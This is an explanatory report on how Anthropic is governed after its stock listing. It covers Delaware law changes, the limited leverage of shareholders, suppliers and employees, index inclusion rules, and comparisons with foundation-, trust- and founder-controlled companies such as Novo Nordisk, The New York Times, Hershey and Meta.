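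Shareholders challenged SB 21 in a case about Clearway Energy, which had bought assets from its majority shareholder in April 2024. An independent committee had approved the purchase, but shareholders had not voted on it, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025). Under the old rule, the majority shareholder would have faced entire fairness review. SB 21 applied to past deals unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025, and this one began in May. The plaintiff argued that legislators had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery and extinguished existing claims.

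On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) welcomed the decision as restoring predictability after *Match Group*. The court decided only that the legislature could make this change, and did not rule on whether Clearway's deal was fair.

How much shareholders lose depends mostly on the committee. Where the controller elects every director, even a formally independent one may hesitate to refuse a deal, and the new law, SB 21, makes it harder to question that director's independence. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* notes that the law added presumptions based on stock exchange standards and predicts that courts will dismiss more cases early. Anthropic is better placed because the trust's directors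 don't owe their seats to the founders. A committee of Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan could turn down the start-up deal without fearing that the founders would vote them out.

SB 21 also makes it harder for shareholders to get documents before they sue, mostly confining them to formal records such as minutes and papers that went to the board. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes this as a limit on "vexatious" demands. In *Drakes Landing*, the judge twice observed that the plaintiffs could have asked for records and had not. Future plaintiffs who do ask may get minutes recording that the board considered all three interests, but not the emails that would show how seriously it did so.

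These rules work better against self-enrichment than against mistaken devotion to a cause. The craigslist judge saw no self-dealing in the staggered board partly because Newmark and Buckmaster gained no money from it. Courts know how to handle the conflict of interest when a founder makes Anthropic overpay for a friend's company, but there is usually no such conflict when a founder gives up $50 billion of shareholders' money for an unsound theory of AI safety without gaining personally.

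### Does PBC status settle the conflict between mission and duty?

Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, considers the end of the *Revlon* duty an important consequence of PBC law, and the *Drakes Landing* opinion cited him on this point. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Ordinary boards that haven't decided to sell have somewhat more freedom to reject a bid than this suggests. But a PBC's directors could openly reject a bid because of what the buyer would do to the public.

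Others doubt that this freedom will restrain the company much. Gadinis himself thought Anthropic's trust could hold it accountable only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit was costly. She also worried that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not know how to measure that benefit. Section 365(b) does not require directors to be right, and a sincere board can easily persuade itself that whatever helps Anthropic grow also helps humanity.

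Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote after *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. Informed directors without conflicts can rely on that permission, but the duty is much weaker because the public can't enforce it and shareholders have little reason to when neglecting the mission makes them money. A charter can impose a firmer rule. According to CNA, OpenAI's board must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, though someone still has to enforce that requirement.

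PBC status therefore resolves the conflict for directors who want to put the mission first, mainly by widening their discretion. The same discretion protects directors who consider the mission and choose revenue every time. Whether Anthropic's directors put the mission first depends much less on section 365 than on whom the trust and the founders choose for the board.

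## What investors, suppliers and employees can still do

Anthropic's shareholders can still sell their shares, sue over false statements, refuse to invest more and embarrass the company at its annual meeting. They cannot outvote the founders, and suits for breach of duty rarely succeed against directors who made an honest mistake. Suppliers can withhold goods and services, and employees can withhold their work, all of which Anthropic needs more urgently than any one shareholder's approval.

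### Selling the shares

When an investor sells shares, another investor buys them, so the company loses no money. Selling therefore disciplines managers only by lowering the share price. At an ordinary company, a low price invites a takeover and forces the company to issue more shares to raise the same amount, which further dilutes the votes of whoever is in control. Raising $20 billion takes about 165 million shares at $121 each but 241 million at $83. Neither effect threatens the founders' control of Anthropic, because a bidder cannot outvote the Class F share and new shares do not dilute it.

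If the share price fell from $121 to $83, each founder would still lose about $9 billion on paper, though they have promised to give most of their wealth away. The effect on staff probably matters more. Asianet Newsable noted that Anthropic listed hiring and keeping skilled employees among its uses for the new money, and a company that pays people partly in stock has to give them more shares when the price drops.

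Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 offering price as late as 25 November, then rose to $121.04 by 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). It is hard to treat either price as investors' judgment of the company's governance, since the founders and the trust had the same powers on both dates.

Mint reported that insiders other than the founders, including early investors, could sell about 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Those shares were worth roughly $26 billion at the offering price. Some holders obtained this right by agreeing to keep the rest of their shares for longer.

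### Funds that have to buy

Much of the market cannot sell a company's shares in protest at its voting structure, because index funds must hold whatever is on a published list. US index funds that invest in American shares held about $14.4 trillion at the end of April 2026, compared with $8.2 trillion in actively managed funds, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Other Mega IPOs Denied Fast Index Entry*.

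The firms that compile the indexes reconsidered their entry rules in 2026, as SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to list. Bloomberg's *SpaceX, other mega IPOs denied fast index entry by S&P* (2026) compared the results:

| Index provider | Wait for a very large new company |
| --- | --- |
| FTSE Russell | 5 trading days |
| Nasdaq (for the Nasdaq-100) | 15 trading days, previously at least three months |
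| S&P Dow Jones (for the S&P 500) | 12 months, with profitability and public-float requirements |

Nasdaq (2026) also dropped its rule that at least 10% of a company's shares must be in the float, the shares outsiders can freely trade. It now counts unlisted shares when it ranks companies by size, which helps a company like Anthropic with a large unlisted class. To limit how much of a small float index funds must buy, it bases a company's weight in the index on no more than three times the value of its float. In Nasdaq's example, a company worth $1 trillion has a float of $60 billion, so its weight is based on $180 billion, about 1% of the index. If funds tracking the index hold $600 billion, they would have to buy about $6 billion of the stock, a tenth of the float.

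Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. More than $800 billion tracks that index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). If the float is the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, it was worth about $136 billion on 3 December. The ratios in Nasdaq's example would give the company a weight of about 2.3%, so funds tracking the index would need about $18 billion of its stock, or 13% of the float. This estimate is rough because the index's total value has changed since Nasdaq wrote the example in the spring.

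Supporters of fast entry to an index argue that the index should reflect the market investors face, including the largest new companies. When Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors, some objected that a short wait before entry could send passive money into unproven or overvalued shares before trading had established a sensible price. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided that size alone did not justify an exception. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated that fast entry to the S&P 500 would force funds to buy about $4.6 billion of Anthropic's stock.

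None of these rules depends on whether shareholders can remove the board. An investor who wants to avoid Anthropic over this issue has to stop tracking the standard indexes or pay a manager to run a version without it.

### What pension funds asked for

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion. In a letter on 15 October, he urged Dario Amodei to delay the listing until Anthropic had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Anthropic listed its shares five weeks later.

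Levine had little bargaining power. The city's funds had about $7 million in Anthropic, roughly 0.002% of their assets, and could not credibly threaten to avoid buying its shares. They track the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, and his office said they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined it, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reported. Ten state attorneys general had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in May, in a letter that called state pension funds likely "forced buyers" of its stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

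The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, opposes structures like Anthropic's because its policy is one vote per share. In 2025 it extended the policy to oppose any other mechanism that separates votes from ownership, as CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* explained. The Class F share clearly conflicts with that policy.

Even so, CII does not appear to have campaigned publicly against Anthropic as it did against SpaceX. Before SpaceX's listing, CII led a coalition of 13 state financial officers who wrote to Elon Musk and his board, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026). The heads of three large public pension systems wrote separately to ask for equal votes per share or a time limit on extra votes, a mostly independent board, and an end to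 clauses forcing shareholders into private arbitration, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost*. Anthropic may have drawn less criticism because a trust chooses most of its board. Critics also had less than four weeks to respond between its public filing and its first day of trading.

### Suing over false statements

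A shareholder who cannot change a decision can still sue if the company misled investors about it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering recover losses if the registration statement was materially false or left out something important. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

If Anthropic's registration statement had described a safety test that nobody carried out, and the shares fell to $60 when this came to light, buyers could claim up to $23 a share under Section 11, the difference from the $83 offering price. For all 1.127 billion shares in the offering, the maximum would be about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had another cause. If the shares were instead trading at $121, buyers would have no loss to claim under Section 11.

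People who bought on the exchange could have more trouble suing under Section 11, because the US Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about the software company Slack, that plaintiffs must trace their shares to the registration statement. If the 315 million insider shares that could trade from the first day were unregistered, a buyer might be unable to show which kind they got. The state officers' letter to SpaceX asked the company to preserve the right to sue under Section 11, according to The Indian Panorama's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*. For false statements after the listing, shareholders can sue under a separate anti-fraud rule, but they must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

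Securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors, but not for the underlying decision. Anthropic could take a serious safety risk without liability under these rules if it described the risk accurately. When a company does pay damages, its current shareholders bear much of the cost, including those who had nothing to do with the false statement.

### Proposals and class votes

Shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting, but most are advisory, so a board can ignore even one that passes. Their main use is to show managers, journalists and regulators how many investors are worried.

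*Investor Views on AI Oversight* examined votes on 15 AI proposals at American companies between mid-2023 and March 2025. Average support, adjusted for insiders' votes, was 30%, nearly double the 16% for environmental and social proposals generally. The four proposals with the most support concerned disinformation and targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold enough votes to defeat any proposal. Among the large index managers, BlackRock backed one of the 15 proposals, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. European managers supported 77% of them on average.

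At Anthropic, the same level of concern would look small. Shareholders other than the founders have about 39% of the general vote, so if 30% of them backed a proposal, the official result would be about 12%. Readers would have to exclude the founders' votes to see how much support the proposal had among other shareholders. Meta's expensive resistance on child safety suggests that such a signal can still be useful to a management that listens.

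Delaware law also gives each class of shares a separate vote on some charter changes, mainly those that would worsen the class's own rights. The founders cannot use the Class F share in a Class A vote. They own about 22% of Class A, so they would need the holders of more than a third of the remaining shares to vote with them to approve such a change. This is the strongest vote public shareholders have, but it can only block changes, and courts interpret it narrowly. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that non-voting shareholders of Fox and Snap had no separate vote on charter changes protecting officers from damages, because the right to sue was not a special right of their class.

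### A president on the nominating committee

Stock exchange rules usually offset some of shareholders' weakness by requiring companies to have a mostly independent board and to leave pay and nominations to independent directors. A controlled company can opt out of both requirements, but it still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

Anthropic uses the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Executives normally cannot serve on that committee because it chooses candidates for the board that supervises executives, including her and her brother.

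Her membership of the committee changes little for the three directors whom shareholders elect, since the founders' votes would defeat any candidate they disliked. It matters more for the trust's fourth director, who needs the committee's consent. The founders have no vote on that seat, but one of them, as a committee member, has a say in who fills it.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies for the exemptions. KSL attributed its controlled status to the trust's power over the board, while Legal 500 linked it to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the start. If the trust's power alone is enough, Anthropic could keep using the exemptions long after the founders' control ends.

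### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of Anthropic, hold non-voting Class N shares but have other ways to put pressure on the company. So do the buyers in the private sale. Zinner noted that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, which gives Anthropic a good reason not to let them help choose its directors.

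Class N holders get a vote where the law requires one for their class. There are roughly 5.5 billion Class N shares (about 13 billion shares in total, less some 7.5 billion in Class A), and Amazon and Google own about two-thirds of them. Together they could block a charter change that specifically harmed Class N.

NDTV Profit noted that Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold all 1.92 billion of its Class N shares to such buyers, they would gain votes that Amazon never had, and the founders' share of the general vote would fall from about 61% to 59%.

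Contracts give Google, AMD and Broadcom more influence than their shares do. Before the listing, Google had offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions. Its $10 billion share purchase counted against that sum, leaving $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD chips. It paid half of that at the listing, so Anthropic gets nothing more until it passes the milestones originally set for that half. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock.

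A supplier could use such terms to bargain over prices or the timing of deliveries, though Zinner found no sign that any had used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier with a large shareholding in Anthropic has a reason for restraint, because harming the company would reduce the value of its own shares. Suppose Google pushed through $5 billion of extra charges that cut Anthropic's market value by 5%. At Anthropic's $1.58 trillion value on 3 December, Google's shares would lose more than $10 billion, so Google would benefit only if weakening a rival were worth the difference. The shares Broadcom recently bought would lose about $70 million in the same fall, which is too little to deter it.

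### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The company can keep these promises only if its sales grow enormously or investors provide more money.

Investors could therefore have strong influence by refusing to provide new money, but the share sale delayed their chance to use it. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion. The listing added about $117 billion after costs, bringing the reserve to nearly $250 billion. Mint reported a Financial Times argument that a weak share price may do little to change management's priorities when the company has so much cash.

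The argument is largely right for the next year or two. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the reserve would cover that three and a half times over even if Anthropic earned nothing. An investor who refused to buy more shares in 2027 might have no leverage, because Anthropic might not be selling any.

Over a longer period it is much weaker. Roughly $830 billion falls due after those 12 months, more than three times the reserve, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing capacity. If growth disappoints, Anthropic will probably have to raise more money from investors or lenders. Lenders can demand terms that shareholders cannot, such as limits on spending or a claim on assets, and can enforce them without votes.

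The reserve also makes it easier for Anthropic to put its mission ahead of revenue. If the board delayed a dangerous model and the company lost $10 billion in revenue, it could still pay its suppliers from the reserve. Without the reserve, it might miss a payment. Suppliers want Anthropic to buy more from them, so their leverage favours growth. Financial pressure is therefore likely to make the company less cautious, contrary to what some investors may hope.

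### Employees who can leave or speak out

Anthropic's revenue over the past year came to more than $6.6 million per employee, according to Legal 500. Few companies depend so heavily on a small staff, and rivals would pay a great deal to hire a few of Anthropic's senior researchers. These researchers have limited Class E votes, but they can also refuse to work on a project, resign, or tell the public what is wrong.

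Resignation is most effective when many employees threaten it together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. People who leave one at a time give up their influence inside the company, and their replacements may be more willing to do the work. OpenAI carried on even after Anthropic's founders left and built a competitor worth more than $1 trillion, and the two companies now race each other.

Now that the company is listed on Nasdaq, an engineer who can sell $20 million of shares no longer needs a salary, while a colleague whose stock awards have yet to vest could lose a fortune by resigning. Early employees are therefore the freest to object, though they are also likely to have the closest ties to the founders.

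Going public also gave staff a new place to take complaints. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers part of large penalties. A researcher who knew that Anthropic had misdescribed a safety test to investors could report it without resigning. A researcher who only thought that an accurately described test was inadequate would have no such claim, and would have to rely on persuasion or the press.

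Employees' bargaining power may not last. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business plan centres on AI systems that improve their own successors. If the company can automate more of its research, it will lose less when researchers refuse to do it.

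## Companies controlled by foundations, trusts and families

Foundations and family trusts have controlled large companies for more than a century, so stewardship has a much longer record in other industries than in AI. The four cases below differ in how much of the company the stewards own and who can stop them.

| Company | Who holds control | Power | Part of the company's stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
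| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% of the votes | About 28% |
| The New York Times Company | Ochs-Sulzberger Trust | Elects 9 of 13 directors | About 1.3% |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | All the votes | 2% |
| Hershey | Milton Hershey School Trust | 77% of the votes in 2002 | About 30% |

### Novo Nordisk: a new board in 24 days

By the autumn of 2025 Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and replaced its chief executive. The nonprofit foundation that controls the company then asked for a largely new board. The directors offered to add a few people with new skills but otherwise maintain continuity, and the two sides could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced a special shareholders' meeting, citing the foundation's majority of the votes as one reason. That majority was enough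 to decide the board election even if every other shareholder opposed the foundation. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors did not stand for re-election.

Only five directors stayed. Employees elect four of them, and the fifth runs Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments. An observer with nearly 20 years in the business, quoted by Fortune (2025), could not recall such a large shake-up. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to chair the company as well. Shareholders elected him on 14 November.

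Some large investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, as the voting adviser ISS had recommended, and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025). Sørensen's two jobs are a reasonable concern, because the foundation's chair ought to demand an explanation from the company's chair if the company does badly, and he now holds both posts. He told shareholders he would stay for three years at most, as Asianet Newsable reported, and Novo Holdings named someone else to take over as its chair. After one nominee withdrew, the foundation left the incoming board to find two more candidates for the next annual meeting, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

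Neither the investors nor the company's managers can remove the foundation's directors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) explains that Danish foundation boards generally choose their own members. However, a public authority supervises these boards.

Novo Nordisk is good evidence that stewards can discipline managers. It is weaker evidence that they would make a successful company give up profit, because the foundation stepped in when the business was struggling, as an ordinary owner would have. Anthropic's trustees could find it harder than the foundation did to install a new board majority. They elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four needs the consent of the board's nominating committee.

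### The New York Times: a family elects the majority

The New York Times Company is the closest listed parallel to Anthropic's trust. Its public Class A shareholders elect four of the 13 directors, and Class B shareholders elect the other nine. The Ochs-Sulzberger family trust owns 94.6% of Class B, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Public shareholders choose their four directors, whereas at Anthropic the founders' votes decide the three seats that the trust does not fill. Class A shareholders have less say on executive pay than most public shareholders, because only Class B holders cast the advisory vote.

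The trust's main aim is to keep the newspaper independent and "unselfishly devoted to the public welfare", a phrase from the will of Adolph Ochs, who bought the paper in 1896. The trust has eight trustees. The trustees generally appoint four of them, and the family members who benefit from the trust elect the other four. Six trustees can remove a colleague without giving a reason. Every other action also needs six votes, so any three trustees can block it.

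The trustees must vote against any deal that would end their control of the newspaper, unless they decide that the deal is the best way to achieve the trust's aim, so a high price alone does not justify a sale. An agreement among family members requires them to convert their Class B shares into Class A before a merger, so they would not get a better price than other shareholders.

The arrangement protects the newspaper from outsiders much better than it protects it from mistakes by the family members who run it. Four of the trustees sit on the company's board, including A.G. Sulzberger, the chair and publisher, and David Perpich, publisher of the sports site The Athletic. If those two voted together, all six other trustees would have to agree to act against them.

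The company has given up some privileges that Anthropic uses. As a controlled company, it could put executives on its nominating committee, but it keeps that committee fully independent. It also nominates each independent director for election by the public shareholders at least once every three years.

The company says its structure helped it concentrate on long-term strategy while many news organisations struggled. That may be true, but family control did not have the same result everywhere. The Bancroft family had extra votes at Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, and agreed to sell to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007. The Times trust has stronger terms and will end 21 years after the death of the last descendant of Ochs's daughter who was alive in December 2000. If one of those descendants was a baby at the time and lives to 90, the trust will last until about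 2111.

### Patagonia: a purpose trust without outside investors

Like Anthropic, the outdoor clothing company Patagonia uses a purpose trust. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the trust all the voting stock. The other 98% of the stock went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes and can support political candidates. Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again* reported that the company expected to pay the collective about $100 million a year from profits it did not reinvest.

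Chouinard said that Earth was now the company's only shareholder, which Fortune (2022) called an overly altruistic summary. The family elects and oversees the trust's leaders, and family members still sit on Patagonia's board. According to Patagonia, the trust's votes give it the right to approve key decisions, including the choice of directors. The trust can also remove a chief executive who abuses the arrangement if the board fails to. A serious dispute between the trust and the managers seems unlikely while the Chouinards lead both, so the arrangement will face a harder test under later generations.

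An independent "protector" monitors the trust and can enforce its purpose. Anthropic has not disclosed an equivalent for its own trust, and the known enforcers are Anthropic itself and its large shareholders. Having a protector makes someone responsible for oversight, but this is useful only if the people being supervised do not choose and pay for a friendly one.

Patagonia's stewards can also turn down profit with an easier conscience. If they refuse a $20 million profit because it would mean polluting a river, the collective has $20 million less for other environmental work, so the trustees can weigh the river against that work. When Anthropic gives up profit, most of the loss falls on investors who may not share its mission. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had put 846.8 million non-voting shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, but they are only about 5% of the company.

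### Hershey: a public official stops the trustees

Milton Hershey and his wife set up a trust in 1909 to fund a boarding school for orphans, and in 1918 he gave the trust control of his chocolate company. The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. The school's trust owns the trustee's stock, so the directors in effect elect themselves.

In July 2002 the Hershey Trust's board announced that it wanted to sell the trust's controlling stake in Hershey. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, and the board said it needed to diversify. The chewing gum maker Wrigley bid $12 billion for the company, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together bid about $10.2 billion, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

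Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop the trustees from selling the company. He argued that a sale would harm its workers and the town that Hershey had built around the factory. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from committing to a sale while he considered the case. He noted that the school already had more income than it could spend, and that state law did not require a trust of that age to diversify. He also thought the trustees had not explained why they could not sell some shares and keep control.

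Two weeks later, President Judge Colins upheld the order because there were reasonable grounds for it (*In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, 2002). One judge dissented, arguing that the trust deed let the trustees sell investments and that no law made the attorney general a co-trustee. He added that if Fisher could intervene before the trustees had agreed to anything, Fisher could involve himself in the decisions of every charity in the state.

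The trustees dropped the sale that month, so no court decided whether it would have betrayed Hershey's purpose. The deed named the school as the trust's purpose, and the sale might have left the school richer and safer. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) compared Hershey's share price with the price expected from normal market movements. The price rose over 25% more than expected on news of the sale and fell nearly 12% more than expected when the trustees cancelled it. The paper calculated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself.

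Those figures measure only what shareholders lost. Part of a buyer's premium may come from closing factories, which Fisher was trying to prevent. He was also running for governor, and the town's residents could vote, unlike most of the school's pupils. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* called the handling of the case outrageous. Klick and Sitkoff argued more generally that elected attorneys general gain little from supervising charities, which makes their attention unreliable.

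Morgan ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt notice of any future plan to sell, and state law now requires them to prove in court that a sale serves the charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. State officials later investigated the trust's spending on property and its board members' pay and perks. They were still investigating when Mondelez, another food company, offered $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, Fortune (2016) reported. Hershey's board unanimously rejected the bid. Few others can hold the trustees accountable. A court ruled that the school's alumni association had no right to challenge them, according to the Capital Research Center.

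Hershey also had the opposite problem of stewards and managers who were too careful. Klick and Sitkoff describe how Milton Hershey's immediate successor feared that swings in cocoa prices would hurt the school. During the boom after the Second World War, he rationed chocolate and built silos to store beans instead of expanding the factories. Decades later, the company still had a much weaker international business than Mars or Nestlé.

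### What research on foundation ownership has found

Foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies in Denmark, even though economic theory suggests that foundation-controlled companies like Novo Nordisk should do badly, because nobody with money at stake can dismiss the people in charge. The foundations' directors receive fixed pay, and those whose foundations control listed companies earn about a third of what the directors of listed companies earn.

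*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of profits, covering 296 listed companies in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, and the rest were family or investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, against 10% for the others. Adjusting for differences such as age and debt widened the gap to between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points. On $10 billion of assets, that would be $240 million to $280 million a year.

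An earlier study, by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other Danish firms between 2003 and 2012:

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Part of assets financed by owners' money | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
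| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Thomsen and colleagues acknowledged that foundation-owned companies have higher survival rates partly because founders usually give a foundation a company that already exists. Suppose that of 100 new companies, 20 last 25 years and 10 last 40. If founders donate only companies that have lasted 25 years, half of the donated companies will reach 40, compared with a tenth of all new companies, even if foundation ownership has no effect. Thomsen and colleagues also counted some mergers as failures to survive, and many foundations' charters require them to keep majority ownership. Compared with family firms alone, foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely to close or be sold in a given year.

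Selection also affects the profit comparison, since founders rarely leave a failing business to a foundation. Schröder and Thomsen replied that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, longer than any founder could have foreseen. This reply is only partly convincing, because the data begin in 2001 and so exclude any company that its foundation ruined in the 1980s. Schröder and Thomsen concluded that foundation ownership is financially competitive but not inherently superior.

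Foundations with a stake in the findings paid for much of this work. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was among the funders of both studies, and *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) had to add funding information that the original paper left out. This does not make the results wrong, but independent replication would be very valuable.

Some foundations are also much better owners than others. Hansmann and Thomsen scored 110 Danish foundations on how strongly their rules led directors to think about the company as its founder would. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. This may be because those foundations' directors were harder for managers to win over or took their role as the founder's stand-ins more seriously, but the data could not separate the two explanations. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews international evidence and is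 favourable to foundation ownership overall, but warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

### Conditions that a fast-growing AI company lacks

Most foundation-owned companies are old and fund their growth largely from profits. Those in Schröder and Thomsen's sample averaged 68 years old. Thomsen and colleagues noted that such companies may find outside capital expensive once they have used the foundation's money. Anthropic is five years old and has promised to spend about $900 billion, so it needs far more outside capital than they do. Relying on outside investors may also lower returns. Listed foundation-owned companies had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than private ones. Schröder and Thomsen suggested that outside investors' demand for short-term earnings might be the reason.

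A Danish founder typically hands the company over to a foundation at the end of a career, and the foundation then supervises professional managers. In the study by Thomsen and colleagues, after a year of losses, managers' departures rose more at foundation-owned companies than at family firms, perhaps because family owners find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. Anthropic's founders still run the company, and with the support of enough employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to supervise them.

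A foundation also loses money when its company does badly. Novo Nordisk's foundation had billions of dollars of its own at risk when it replaced the board. Anthropic's trust has no economic stake in the company.

As a further check, Danish law makes a founder's gift to a foundation irrevocable and requires the foundation to publish annual reports and submit to a public supervisor, who can reduce directors' pay. The supervisor has rarely done so, and IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies between countries. In the United States, attorneys general supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's trust is not known to have any public supervisor. American founders cannot simply copy the Danish model, because a 1969 tax law generally prevents private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

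Foundation ownership was associated with especially strong results in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality. Schröder and Thomsen think customers may trust an owner that has less reason to cheat them. Few buyers of an AI model can judge its safety, so they could also value a credible steward.

But the research measures profits, jobs and survival, which become visible over years. Novo Nordisk's foundation could see sales and market share before it acted, and a late decision could still help the company. Anthropic's trustees may have to judge a danger before it has caused any harm, without comparable figures, and withholding a model does little good once someone has misused it.

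## Founder control at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and DeepSeek

Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and DeepSeek have no trust or foundation that chooses directors on behalf of a mission. Their founders control them directly but own very different portions of the equity.

| Company | Controller | Votes | Equity | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect |
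| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | At least 6% | The board, which Page and Brin's votes elect |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.3% | About 46% | Only Musk, through his Class B shares |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Not public | 34% held directly before the first outside funding | In practice, probably only Liang |

Sundar Pichai of Alphabet is the only one of the four chief executives who does not control his company, so he needs other people's approval to keep his job. Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

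### What outside shareholders voted for

Meta and Alphabet give insiders ten votes for each Class B share and the public one vote for each Class A share. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B stock, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of responsible investors.

On 27 May 2026 Meta's shareholders rejected a proposal against the dual-class structure by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg's shares carry about 3.42 billion votes, so if he voted them all against the proposal, other shareholders cast only about 230 million votes against it. *Meta AGM Results*, from the governance newsletter corpgov, subtracts his votes in this way for every item on the ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) does the same for Alphabet's vote on 5 June, removing all Class B votes,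 including the few held by people other than Page and Brin.

| Shareholder proposal, 2026 | Official support | Estimated outside support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: child safety in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Alphabet: equal voting | 31.1% | 95.9% |
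| Alphabet: oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want equal voting rights, but they would have defeated every AI proposal even without the founders' votes, so founder control did not override an outside majority on AI in 2026. Large funds may put less effort into proposals that cannot win, so these figures could understate their concern.

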